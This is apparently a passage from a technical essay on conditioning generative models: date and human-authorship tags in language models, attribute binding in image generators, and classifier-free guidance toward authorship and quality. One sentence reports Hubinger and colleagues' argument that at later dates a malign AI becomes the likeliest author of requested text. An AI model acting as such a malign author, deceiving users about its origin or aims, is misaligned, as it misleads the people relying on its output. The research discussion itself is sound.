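Some developers avoid the problem by leaving later text out of the training data. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) continued pretraining year by year and saved a model for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) and *DatedGPT* (2026) also offer series of models with fixed end dates. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text and combined only those whose slice ended before the date of the question, which cut errors from future knowledge by up to 15%. A model whose training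 text ends before language models became common has hardly any AI prose to imitate, so it doesn't need a human tag, but it also knows nothing of the research since then.

### Date order or date tags

Hubinger and colleagues suggest two ways to get real forecasts, one of which is to train on documents in date order. The network then always predicts text from later than anything it has seen, so a request for next month's text is the same kind of task. But they note that small steps between dates train the network only on short-range prediction, while large steps give it very few examples. They hope that a model that can reliably predict a minute ahead could be improved to predict much further, though forecasting decades ahead would take a far larger improvement.

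Their other suggestion is the true date tag described in the first section. A network might still treat a tag of 2040 as a possible mistake, so they would add further observations to rule this out, as they would for fiction.

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) gives a reason why the two may undo each other, though it seems natural to do both. Zhao and Zhu generated biographies of 25,000 invented people, each with 1,000 records between 2000 and 2024. Every record began with its year. They trained one model on each person's records in date order and another on all the records shuffled. The model trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any year. The other did well on the period it had just been trained on but soon forgot earlier ones, and the year in a question made little difference to its answers.

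The reason is in the loss. Let $F$ be a fact to look up, such as a person's employer, $V$ its value and $Y$ the year. The most that a network can reduce its loss by using the year is the mutual information, the measure from the translation experiments, between the year and the value for a given fact:

$$L_{\text{without year}} - L_{\text{with year}} = I(V; Y \mid F)$$

Suppose someone spent 12 years at one company and 12 at another. In shuffled data, the year determines which employer is correct, and using it lowers the network's loss by 0.69 nats per sentence. In date order, nearby records nearly all name the same employer, so using the year lowers the loss by almost nothing. The network can copy the employer from recent records, so training does little to teach it what the date means.

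A network trained on documents in date order would probably respond to the tag 2040 with text much like the last text it read. A network trained on shuffled documents would use the tag, but would have had no practice at predicting years later than all its data. Zhao and Zhu worked with artificial facts that change slowly and with models of at most 682 million parameters, so a network trained on real news might give the date more weight. They found a way of organising the data that keeps old knowledge and lets later updates use little compute, but they didn't test it on forecasts. A developer could also shuffle tagged documents for most of training and put only the final part in date order.

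### A human author in 2040

Suppose the model follows the forecast reading and the user adds a human tag. The tag becomes weaker evidence of human authorship as AIs write more of the web, so it should be weaker for later dates. Suppose also that the collector mistakes 1 in 100 AI documents for human ones and never makes the opposite mistake. The table applies the earlier odds calculation to made-up shares of AI documents. In the last column, the user also asks for a quality that is ten times as common among AI documents as among human ones.

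| Share of that year's documents by AIs | Chance of an AI author, given the human tag | The same, with higher quality requested |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 8% | 47% |
| 99% | 50% | 91% |

In the last row, text tagged as human has at most an even chance of being human-written, even before the user asks for any particular quality. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that the later the date, the less improbable the requested text has to be for a malign AI to be its most likely author.

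The human tag also affects how the predictor reads the date. Suppose that, given only the date 2040, the predictor assigns 50% to a real document from 2040, 45% to present-day fiction and 5% to a misdated page. Suppose it also expects a human tag on 5% of real documents from 2040 and on 90% of today's fiction and misdated pages. Once the human tag is added, the probability of a real 2040 document falls to about 5% and the probability of fiction rises to about 85%. The more the predictor expects AIs to write most future documents, the more strongly the tag suggests that the document isn't from the future. The likely result is a story by a present-day person, which fits the human tag but not the date and contains no research from 2040.

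A date soon after the training data ends avoids most of these problems. The share of AI authors will have changed little, and a forecast is more plausible because the training data doesn't show exactly when collection stopped. But human research from next year will be only slightly better than this year's, so the user gains little by asking for it.

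## What do image generators show about combining attributes?

Image generators also struggle with combined requests, and their mistakes are easier to see. When a prompt asks for "a red cube and a blue sphere", the model has to give each colour to the right object, which researchers call attribute binding. It can swap the colours, let the red leak onto part of the sphere, or leave out a colour or a whole object.

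In *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, can omit objects or give them the wrong colour. In one picture it drew a bowl but not the blue cat that the prompt also asked for, and in another it painted a bench yellow when the colour belonged to something else. *Divide & Bind Your Attention for Improved Generative Semantic Nursing* (2023) shows a colour leaking between objects, in a picture of a car whose front is partly the green meant for a balloon.

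### How a colour reaches the wrong object

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture is left. It works on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent. Before the first step, a separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into one vector per token. At every step, a mechanism called cross-attention gives each token a weight for each patch of the picture. The weights for a patch add up to 1, and a token with a larger weight has more influence on what appears there.

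One suspected cause of bad binding is the text encoder. Its vector for each word also carries information about the surrounding words, so in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" the vector for "cat" includes some information about "blue". If the vector for "bowl" does too, the error is present before image generation begins. Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrious*, suggest that CLIP may limit how well such models handle complex scenes. Newer generators use language models such as T5 instead of CLIP or alongside it.

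Cross-attention is the other suspected cause. Chefer and colleagues point out that a patch can attend to any token, but nothing ensures that every token gets attention from at least one patch. If no patch attends much to "cat", the generator leaves the cat out of the picture.

Their fix, Attend-and-Excite, changes the latent while the model generates the picture and needs no retraining. Suppose that at some step the strongest attention any patch gives to "bowl" is 0.7, and the strongest for "cat" is 0.2. The program then does the following:

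1. It runs the network on the current latent and reads off a 16-by-16 attention map for each token. It ignores the token that marks the start of the prompt, which always gets a large share, and rescales the others.
2. It blurs the maps for "bowl" and "cat", so that a single stray patch can't pass for an object, and finds the peak of each map.
3. It subtracts each peak from 1, which gives a loss of 0.3 for the bowl and 0.8 for the cat, and keeps the larger one, $\mathcal{L} = 0.8$.
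4. It works out which small change to the latent $z$ would reduce this loss and makes it: $z' = z - \alpha \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.
5. It runs the network again on $z'$ to remove some noise as usual.

The program does this for the first half of the 50 steps, because later steps no longer move objects around. At three of those steps it repeats the change until every object's peak reaches a minimum, which rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 0.8. Chefer and colleagues spread the repeats out because too many changes at once can push the latent away from anything the network was trained on, making the picture incoherent.

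This procedure has no step for colours, but Chefer and colleagues expect it to improve them because the vector for "cat" already contains information about "blue", so strengthening "cat" also strengthens its colour.

Later methods work on the colours directly. SynGen, from *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023), makes the attention map of each attribute match that of its object. On the prompts from the Attend-and-Excite study, human raters found correct binding in 95% of cases, compared with 59% for Stable Diffusion, and wrong binding in 24%, compared with 69%. Some images count in both figures because a colour can cover its own object and also leak. On the ABC-6K prompts, correct binding rose only from 53% to 64%, and SynGen left out objects in 34% of cases, hardly fewer than Stable Diffusion's 37%. *CoBind* (2026) adds a penalty when the attention for "red" covers the sphere as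 well as the cube.

### How well do current models do?

The first benchmarks for combining attributes are from 2023. T2I-CompBench has 300 test prompts each for binding colours, shapes and textures. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024), it scores the pictures with a model that answers questions about images. The benchmark's successor, *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), includes combinations that break real-world constraints, to check whether models have just memorised common ones. *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) sampled 100 of T2I-CompBench's complex prompts and judged 22% subjective or contradictory, including one about a jagged zigzag nestled between a smooth curve and a curved line.

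*GenEval* (2023) uses object-detection software to check images generated from 553 prompts, some of which ask for two objects in two different colours. The best score was 0.61 when the benchmark came out and is now around 0.90. *RAISE* (2026) and *VisionDirector* (2025) both reached 0.94 by checking each picture against the prompt and revising it.

These scores may even be too low. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that GenEval agreed well with human judgement in 2023 but has since drifted far from it, because its detector doesn't work well on newer models' pictures. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck pictures that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged that some in every category, including colour binding, did follow the prompt. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, but simple colour binding is probably close to solved.

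Image generators do not reliably meet harder requests. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts for *GenOlympiad* that they expected the best models to fail. One group of prompts describes scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team with the lowest score celebrating its loss. The table gives the percentage of pictures that met every requirement.

| Model | Prompts against common sense | All prompts |
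|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 23.0 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 27.8 | 23.9 |

OpenAI's image models have more than tripled their score on the common-sense group over four versions. These prompts weren't harder for the leading models than the rest of the benchmark, although the groups may differ in difficulty for other reasons. In the row with rewritten prompts, a language model first spelled out what each prompt implied, and the same image model scored 10 points higher on the common-sense group. So some of the failures come from how the image model interprets the prompt, even though it can already draw what the user wanted.

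### From objects to whole documents

Matching each attribute to the right object is mostly not a problem for an authorship tag, because the tag describes the whole document. The exception is a document with parts by different authors, such as a person's comments around a chatbot's answer. The missing cat is a closer parallel, since nothing in a language model ensures that it attends to a tag either.

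The image-generator finding that applies best to authorship tags is that models can struggle to separate attributes that were correlated in training. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an advanced image generator that included a red strawberry among its pictures for "yellow strawberry". The prompt named only one object, so the model hadn't mixed up the colours of two objects. Pictures of strawberries nearly always show red ones, and captions rarely mention the colour. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but had trouble with pandas, often changing the background or lighting to the requested colour and leaving the panda black and white. A language model might similarly respond to a human tag by putting a human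 name in the byline and still writing machine prose.

### Leaving out a combination

Okawa and colleagues tested this with small pictures of a single circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. They gave the model a code for each attribute instead of a written prompt, which ruled out the text encoder as a cause of failure. They trained it on four of the eight combinations and asked it to generate the other four.

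The model learned to produce all the new combinations. It took about 20 passes through the data to learn those that differed from a training combination in one attribute. It took about 40 to learn small blue triangles, which differed from every training combination in at least two attributes. Until then, it mostly drew them in red, the majority colour in its data.

Success on the last combination came suddenly, although the model had been improving at each attribute gradually. Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If a model has a chance $p$ of learning each of $n$ attributes at every step, the probability that it has learned all of them after $t$ steps is

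$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If $p$ is 5%, the model has a 64% chance of having learned a given attribute after 20 steps, but only a 26% chance of having learned all three. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 87%. An experimenter who scores only fully correct outputs would therefore see little progress for a long time. If a language model failed to produce superb human work, it might be because it hadn't yet learned one of the two tags well enough, rather than because it couldn't combine them.

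A second experiment deliberately used a poor set of training combinations. The code for "small" occurred only with triangles, and the data had no large triangles of the same colour for comparison. When Okawa and colleagues asked this model for a small circle, it drew a small triangle. Adding large blue triangles during fine-tuning didn't help, and adding the missing small circles overwrote what the model had learned about other combinations.

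In the first experiment, too, "small" had occurred with only one shape. But the data also contained large objects that were otherwise the same, so the network could learn how size alone changes a picture. The equivalent for text is a corpus that contains ordinary AI documents as well as superb ones. The network could then learn what the quality score changes when the author stays the same, as in the chess example, where AIs play at every level. Without the ordinary documents, it couldn't tell which of the two tags determines the style.

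### How many examples does it take?

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples of one combination from 0 to 300. About 10 pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colour. It needed more examples to learn to change shape, and below a certain number of large red triangles it didn't learn to at all. They suggest that developers who want to keep a model from learning something harmful may not have to remove every example. By the same logic, a few AI documents with a human tag might have no effect on a network, whereas an ideal predictor would weigh them in proportion to their number. This is speculative, because the datasets had only 5,000 pictures, and a large language model may learn from much rarer patterns.

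Rare values also need longer training, because even after the model was perfect on the combinations it had seen, it took many more steps to combine a rare value correctly. In a test with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which women outnumber men, the model was slow to learn to generate men in combinations far from the training data. A developer who stops training when the loss levels off could easily miss this later improvement. More data of the same kind may not help much if, as the 2026 finding mentioned earlier suggests, image generators benefit more from a greater variety of combinations than from a larger dataset.

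### When one attribute is easier to see

A model might fail to produce superb human writing because the style of AI prose is more noticeable than its quality, or because the quality is more noticeable than the style. Park, Okawa and colleagues varied how visible each attribute was, for example by using a stronger or weaker contrast between red and blue. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The models learned the more visible attribute first, so early in training they responded to the unseen combination with something close to a training combination. If size was easier to see than colour, they drew small red circles.

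By about 6,000 training steps the model could draw small blue circles, but ordinary prompts didn't reliably produce them. The researchers got them by changing the network's internal activations or by exaggerating the colour code, for example by raising blue from 0.6 to 0.7. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others still failed. Guidance, covered in the next section, also worked only once the model had this hidden ability.

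Photos gave a similar result. When the training data had no women in hats, the model still drew women without hats after two million steps, but changing its activations could put hats on them. So a language model that writes ordinary prose when asked for superb human work may still be able to write superb human prose, and prompting alone can't rule this out.

Park, Okawa and colleagues then left blue triangles out of the data again and deleted the word "red" from some of the captions for red triangles. With every caption intact, a request for a blue triangle produced one. As they deleted the word from more captions, the same request produced purple triangles, and when they deleted it from all of them, it produced red ones. The network had learned redness as part of the meaning of "triangle". With half of the captions incomplete, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps, although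 exaggerating the colour code gave perfect results after about 1,000.

So for text, missing tags may do as much harm as wrong ones. If excellent AI documents often lack the AI tag, the network could learn to associate the top quality score with AI style. Leaving the quality score off many documents, to make the network rely on the authorship tag, could instead teach it that the human tag means ordinary quality. The image models were tiny and drew one shape at a time, so the size of either effect in a language model is unknown.

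### Quality, year and artist tags

Illustration models are the closest parallel to human-authorship tags, because their developers put quality, date and artist in the same caption. Park, Koh and colleagues trained Illustrious on millions of drawings from Danbooru, a website whose users tag and rate anime pictures. The training captions list the number of people, the characters, a content rating, general tags, the artist, a quality label and a period, in that order. The quality labels come from users' scores, with "masterpiece" for the top 8%. The period labels run from "oldest", for pictures up to about 2017, to "newest", for about 2023.

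The scores depended on when a picture was posted and on its content rating. In a made-up example, if 1% of the old pictures and 15% of the new ones scored above a fixed cut-off, "masterpiece" would be 15 times as common among new pictures, and a user who asked for an old masterpiece might get a modern style. Park, Koh and colleagues therefore ranked scores within a moving window instead of using a fixed cut-off.

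A developer could rank human and AI documents separately in the same way. Every combination of tags would then exist in the data, and none of the tags would be false. But "top quality" would mean the best human work when paired with the human tag and the best AI work when paired with the AI tag. A user could safely combine the human and "top quality" tags to get excellent human work, but would have no tag for requesting anything better.

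A quality tag probably also brings its own style. The top 8% of pictures on a website share whatever its users like, which may include certain subjects, colours and artists. This is an inference from how the developers made the labels, not a measured result. Park, Koh and colleagues similarly criticise models trained on attractive pictures with the artists' names removed, because these models can reproduce the artists' styles without crediting them. They prefer to attach each style to its artist's name, even if the model's default style looks dull. An authorship tag could similarly let the network attach the AI style to the tag instead of the quality score.

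Park, Koh and colleagues' experience with missing tags fits the experiment on red triangles. Developers often drop random tags during training so that a model can cope with short prompts. Park, Koh and colleagues found that this sometimes led to provocative pictures, and fixed the problem by never dropping the tags for such content. The content then stayed attached to its tags, so leaving the tags out of a prompt kept it out of the picture. They also sometimes exempted the names of characters and artists from dropping, and report that the model mixed up characters' features less often.

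Words with two meanings also caused trouble. An early version of Illustrious handled the prompt "1boy, doctor, masterpiece, looking at viewer" poorly. On Danbooru, "doctor" can be a profession or a particular character, and the pictures show far more women than men. Later versions did better after the developers removed unfocused annotations and added synthetic pictures and captions.

*Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar model in which the brightness of the starting noise overrides the prompt. SDXL, the generator both teams started from, can't draw a completely black picture. Even the noisiest pictures in its training showed a trace of their average brightness, and the network learned to rely on it. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is a medium grey, so SDXL keeps the picture at medium brightness whatever the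 prompt asks for. Hair and clothes can come out in the wrong colour for the same reason. Ossa and colleagues added training steps with pure noise, where the prompt was the only clue to brightness, and the model could then draw black. This is the same remedy as training the output half of a translation model with the source sentence blanked out.

They also gave more weight in training to pictures with rare tags and less to those with very common ones. This helps the model learn an unusual character or object. It helps less with an unusual pair of common tags, because the method counts how often each tag occurs, not how often two occur together. If a pair never appears in the data, the method has no examples of it to weight more heavily.

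## Does stronger conditioning make a tag hold?

When a model follows a condition only weakly, a user can exaggerate the condition's effect during generation. Almost all modern text-to-image generators do this with classifier-free guidance, which also works on language models. Strengthening a human-authorship tag this way might make the model predict a human author, or it might only make the text look more human.

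### The guidance formula

Let $w$ be a candidate for the next token and $c$ the condition. All the probabilities below also depend on the text so far. Guidance gives each token the weight $p(w)\,p(c \mid w)^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid w)$ is proportional to $p(w \mid c)/p(w)$, so

$$\log p'(w) = \log p(w) + \gamma\,[\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(w)]$$

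up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A strength of 0 ignores the condition, 1 is ordinary conditioning, and anything above 1 exaggerates the condition. A negative strength steers away from it.

One network can make both predictions. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the method for image generators, sometimes replaces the condition with an empty token during training.

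Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with the human tag and 0.5 each without it. At a strength of 3, the weights are 0.5 × 1.2³ = 0.864 and 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256, which normalize to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23.

If the model ignores the tag, the two predictions are equal, the bracket is zero, and guidance has no effect at any strength. A network that learned to predict AI style from the top quality score alone might ignore the human tag whenever that score is present, even if the tag worked well on ordinary documents.

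A user can also contrast the human tag with the AI tag, rather than with no tag, by replacing $p(w)$ with $p(w \mid \text{AI tag})$. Users of image generators call this a negative prompt. If the AI tag gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, a strength of 2 produces the same 0.77 and 0.23 as before.

### Whole documents and single tokens

Applying the formula to a whole document $x$ would mean sampling in proportion to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$. Setting the strength $\gamma$ to 2 would be like conditioning on two independent human tags instead of one.

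Language models apply guidance to one token at a time, which isn't the same. At each step, the program divides the weights by their sum:

$$Z_i = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<i})^{1-\gamma}\, p(w \mid x_{<i}, c)^{\gamma}$$

The probability of the whole document is therefore $p(x)\,[p(x \mid c)/p(x)]^{\gamma}$ divided by the product of all the $Z_i$. These sums depend on the tokens already written, so they differ between documents and don't cancel. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to language models but left the sums out of its derivation. *Progress by Pieces* (2025) also omits them in its derivation for image generators that work token by token.

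The difference between whole-document and token-by-token guidance matters for authorship. Suppose that humans write half of all documents and AIs write the other half, and that the last word always reveals which. Humans choose the first of two opening words 60% of the time and AIs choose it 40% of the time, so without a tag it appears 50% of the time. A complete document has either a 100% or a 0% chance of carrying the human tag, and raising either number to a power above 0 leaves it unchanged. Whole-document guidance at any strength above 0 would therefore choose the first opening word 60% of the time, as humans do. Token-by-token guidance at a strength of 3 chooses it 77% of the time, which exaggerates the human preference without making the document's authorship any more certain.

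Correcting for this exactly is infeasible because the sum over whole sequences has $N^L$ terms for $N$ possible tokens and a length of $L$, as *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. Like FUDGE, token-by-token guidance also has to evaluate a finished work from its beginning, a problem that *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) describes in chemistry.

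### Results with language models

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, mostly at a strength of 1.5. Guidance raised the smallest LLaMA model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 73.6% to 81.3%, but lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 56.0% to 52.7%. It runs the network twice per token, and the researchers estimate that it improves performance about as much as doubling the model's size.

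Stronger conditioning reduced variety in programming tests. At a strength of 1, a 350-million-parameter model solved 11.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 22.0% at least once in 100 attempts. At a strength of 1.1, it solved 11.8% on the first attempt but only 20.1% in 100 attempts. At a strength of 2, the figures fell to 8.6% and 17.6%. The model stopped solving some problems that it had previously solved occasionally, which is worrying if superb human work is among its rarer outputs.

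Sanchez and colleagues also used guidance to make GPT4All, an instruction-tuned chatbot, follow instructions about its tone. They contrasted each instruction with the chatbot's default instruction. At a strength of 3, people thought the guided answer followed the instruction better than the unguided one 75% of the time, and it stayed just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance fell at strengths of 4 and above. Asked to explain a political scandal enthusiastically, the unguided chatbot ignored the instruction about tone, while the version guided at a strength of 5 began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!", which few enthusiastic people would write.

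The test described earlier from *URLs Help, Topics Guide* also covered guidance, with both topic tags and quality scores. GPT-4o rated continuations of health and history prompts out of 10. The last column gives results for a model that never saw a tag in training but received the same tag text and guidance.

| Prompts and tag | No tag | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 | Model trained without tags, strength 1.5 |
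|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | 7.66 |
| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 6.04 |
| Health, top quality score | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.09 |
| History, top quality score | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | 7.04 |

Guidance improved every rating of the tagged models, even where the plain tag had no effect. Training with the tags helped in three of the four cases. In the other, the untagged model did better, presumably because "Quality Score: 5" already has a meaning in ordinary English. The researchers chose a guidance strength of 1.5 after comparing GPT-4o's ratings at several strengths, which may have inflated the ratings with guidance. The texts were only 64 tokens long.

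They also asked a tagged model why Julius Caesar was assassinated, using a tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. With no guidance towards the tag, the model's answer was that he was trying to become king. At a strength of 1, the answer was that his killers feared his power, but the text then moved on to Roman tunics. At 2, the reason given was his taste in make-up, and at 4 it was that he wore too much jewellery. The tag held at these two strengths, but the answers were false. A fashion blogger would probably know why Caesar died, so the text fits the tag better than a real blogger's would.

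Although these results go back to 2023, large language models still don't widely use guidance when generating text, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies guidance during training instead.

### What does guidance sample from?

Theorists have studied this mostly in diffusion models, where guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt at each noise level. Many papers assumed that the finished images follow $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, disproved this with an exactly solvable example. The data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 2, or variance 1 when the condition applies. At a guidance strength of $\gamma = 3$, the formula gives a variance of 0.5, but two standard sampling procedures with perfect predictions give 0.39 and 0.25.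 The results differ because guidance sharpens the distribution after adding noise, which is not equivalent to sharpening it first and then adding noise.

Bradley and Nakkiran show that guidance amounts to alternating between removing noise, as ordinary conditioning would, and moving the sample randomly towards a sharpened distribution. So guidance pushes samples towards good examples of the condition, but nobody can tell from the formula how often each kind of output will appear.

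*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies two classes that don't overlap. Every point belongs to one class for certain, as with the documents whose last word reveals the author, so the formula gives the same result at every strength. The actual samples still drift to the edge of their class farthest from the other class, and they become less varied. Chidambaram and colleagues call these extreme points "archetypes". They also construct cases in which a tiny error in the network's predictions, combined with strong enough guidance, moves samples outside the data. They suggest using the largest strength that still keeps the samples inside.

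Two other studies have similar findings. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found that one kind of diffusion model that generates tokens departs from the formula whenever guidance is stronger than ordinary conditioning, though only slightly when guidance is weak. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that classifier guidance pushes samples away from the boundary between classes, where the classifier is uncertain.

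For authorship, that boundary is text either a person or a machine could have written, which includes much careful technical prose. A strong human tag would steer away from such text and towards text only a person would write, perhaps with slang, anecdotes, grudges and typing errors, none of which makes a proof better. This is an extrapolation from small mathematical models, but the example of Caesar's jewellery suggests that language models behave similarly.

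### Steering away from the wrong output

Guidance has had more clear-cut success at preventing a specific mistake. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, used it against translations in the wrong language. If the user wants German and the model tends to write English, they compute

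$$p(w \mid \text{German tag}) - \lambda\, p(w \mid \text{English tag})$$

and choose tokens with a high result. This subtracts probabilities instead of logarithms, but the idea is the same, and it too does nothing when the model ignores the tag.

They also subtracted the model's predictions for a random sentence, to stop the model from inventing content. They weighted this contrast at 0.7 and the language contrast at 0.1. The table counts the wrong-language outputs among 57,684 translations.

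| | M2M-100, in English | M2M-100, in the source language | SMaLL-100, in English | SMaLL-100, in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 260 | 55 | 54 | 63 |
| Random sentence | 375 | 47 | 78 | 70 |
| Random sentence and wrong languages | 88 | 28 | 16 | 21 |

The random-sentence contrast alone made the model write English more often. This is probably because the run with the random sentence also has the German tag, so subtracting it removes some of that tag's effect. Strengthening one condition can therefore weaken another, and the second contrast was needed to correct this. Similarly, a user who strengthens the quality condition may have to strengthen the human tag to preserve its effect.

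These models rarely chose the wrong language even without guidance, so the experiment doesn't show whether guidance could make a tag work when it usually fails. Llama 2's chat models are a harder case because they very often answered in English when asked for German. Increasing the language contrast generally reduced this, and translation quality fell only above a strength of 0.7.

Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, steered image generators away from machine-made pictures. Their method, SIMS, doesn't use an authorship tag:

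1. They train a generator on real photos, or take an existing one.
2. They use it to make a large set of synthetic pictures.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the generator on those pictures, which makes its flaws worse.
4. They generate new pictures with the original, using the copy as the negative prompt.

On one set of photos, the original scored 2.56 on FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. The copy scored 6.07, and the original steered away from the copy scored 1.73. Across four datasets, SIMS lowered the score by 32% to 57%. *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs* (2026) reports that this kind of guidance lowered another generator's score from 8.34 to 7.59, and that altering the geometry of the synthetic pictures first lowered it to 6.92. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own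 Samples* (2026) describes a related method, Neon, which avoids running two networks by moving the generator's weights away from the copy's.

SIMS is the closest analogue to steering text away from AI authorship. A developer could apply it to text by contrasting a model with a copy fine-tuned on its own prose. This would address the problem described earlier, in which a model's habits accumulate until the text reads like a machine's. However, SIMS moves its output only toward the real photos, not beyond them. The text equivalent would imitate human writing more accurately, including its ordinary quality.

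### Steering towards higher quality

Guidance on a quality condition can produce better results than the training data. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, trained simulated robots on recordings, as in the return-conditioned experiments, and then guided them towards a goal. Let $\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)$ be how often the recordings take action $a$ in situation $s$. The guided robot chooses actions in proportion to

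$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\; p(\text{goal} \mid s, a)^{\gamma}$$

Stronger conditioning helps in the earlier example, where the good action appears in 1% of the recordings and ordinary conditioning picks it only half the time. At a strength of 2, the weights are 0.01 × 0.99² for the good action and 0.99 × 0.01² for the bad one, so the robot picks the good action 99% of the time.

Frans and colleagues used a guidance strength of 3 on 24 simulated tasks. Guidance raised the success rate from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in a task that required moving a cube by sight. It did worse than ordinary conditioning on a few tasks, including a maze with teleporters, where success fell from 46% to 41%. In general, performance improved with strength up to a point and then collapsed.

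In another set of experiments, their label said only whether an action was better than average. A yes-or-no label gives a weight of 1 or 0, so in theory the conditioning strength shouldn't matter, but they found that raising it could still help. Chidambaram and colleagues also found that behaviour departed from the formula, but here the exaggeration was useful. Exaggerating "better than average" may well give something better still, but there is no particular reason to expect good results from exaggerating "human".

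Guidance on a quality score removes random scoring errors but not systematic ones. If one ordinary essay in a million gets the top score by chance, a guidance strength of 2 makes that one in a trillion. If the scorer always overrates essays with long reference lists, the score is predictable from the text, and stronger guidance favours such essays more. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a version for sequences that combines a guidance term for every possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability and reward, instead of aiming only at the top score. This should reduce the pull toward rare high scores, but systematic errors would remain because it relies on the same scorer.

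### Two conditions with separate strengths

A user who wants superb human work can give the human tag $h$ and the quality condition $q$ a strength each:

$$\log p'(w) = \log p(w) + \gamma_h\,[\log p(w \mid h) - \log p(w)] + \gamma_q\,[\log p(w \mid q) - \log p(w)]$$

This is the product rule with adjustable powers. The model makes three predictions per token, one with no tags and one with each of the two tags alone, so the training data must include documents with each tag left off.

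The earlier corpus has 999 million ordinary human documents, 100 superb human ones, and a billion AI documents, of which a million are superb. Each AI document has a 0.1% chance of a human tag, and each ordinary document has a one-in-a-million chance of the top score. The table shows what whole-document guidance would produce for this corpus.

| Strength of human tag | Strength of quality condition | Ordinary human work | Superb human work | Superb AI work |
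|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48% | 5% | 48% |
| 2 | 1 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 2 | under 0.1% | 99% | 1% |

Strengthening the conditioning on the human tag alone lowers quality, and strengthening it on quality alone overrides the tag. Strengthening both gives the user almost exactly what they asked for, which is the best case for guidance in this subject. But this result depends on the 100 superb human documents and on the network having learned what they look like.

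Without those 100 documents, raising both strengths to 2 gives superb AI work 99.9% of the time. This happens by elimination, because everything left has a combined weight of about one document in two billion. At such low weights, the network's mistakes start to matter. Suppose it gives garbled text a probability of one in a billion and wrongly estimates that such text has a 90% chance of each tag. Garbled text would then make up less than 0.1% of the output with both strengths at 1, 57% with both at 2, and over 99% with both at 3. Each condition alone favors text like many training documents, but the two together can favor text unlike any of them, where training has not corrected the network's estimates.

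### Human authorship or human style?

The table assumes that AI documents get human tags through random errors, such as a lost label on a page that clearly reads like a chatbot's. Guidance makes these errors count for much less. At a strength of 2, an error with a 0.1% chance counts as one in a million, so raising the strength has the same effect as cleaning the labels.

Stronger conditioning does not help with AI documents that got a human tag because they read like human work. Suppose that all 1,000 wrongly tagged superb AI documents are indistinguishable from the 100 by humans. The network has to give both groups the same chance of a human tag, so guidance multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, whatever its strength. An AI author therefore stays ten times as likely as a human one.

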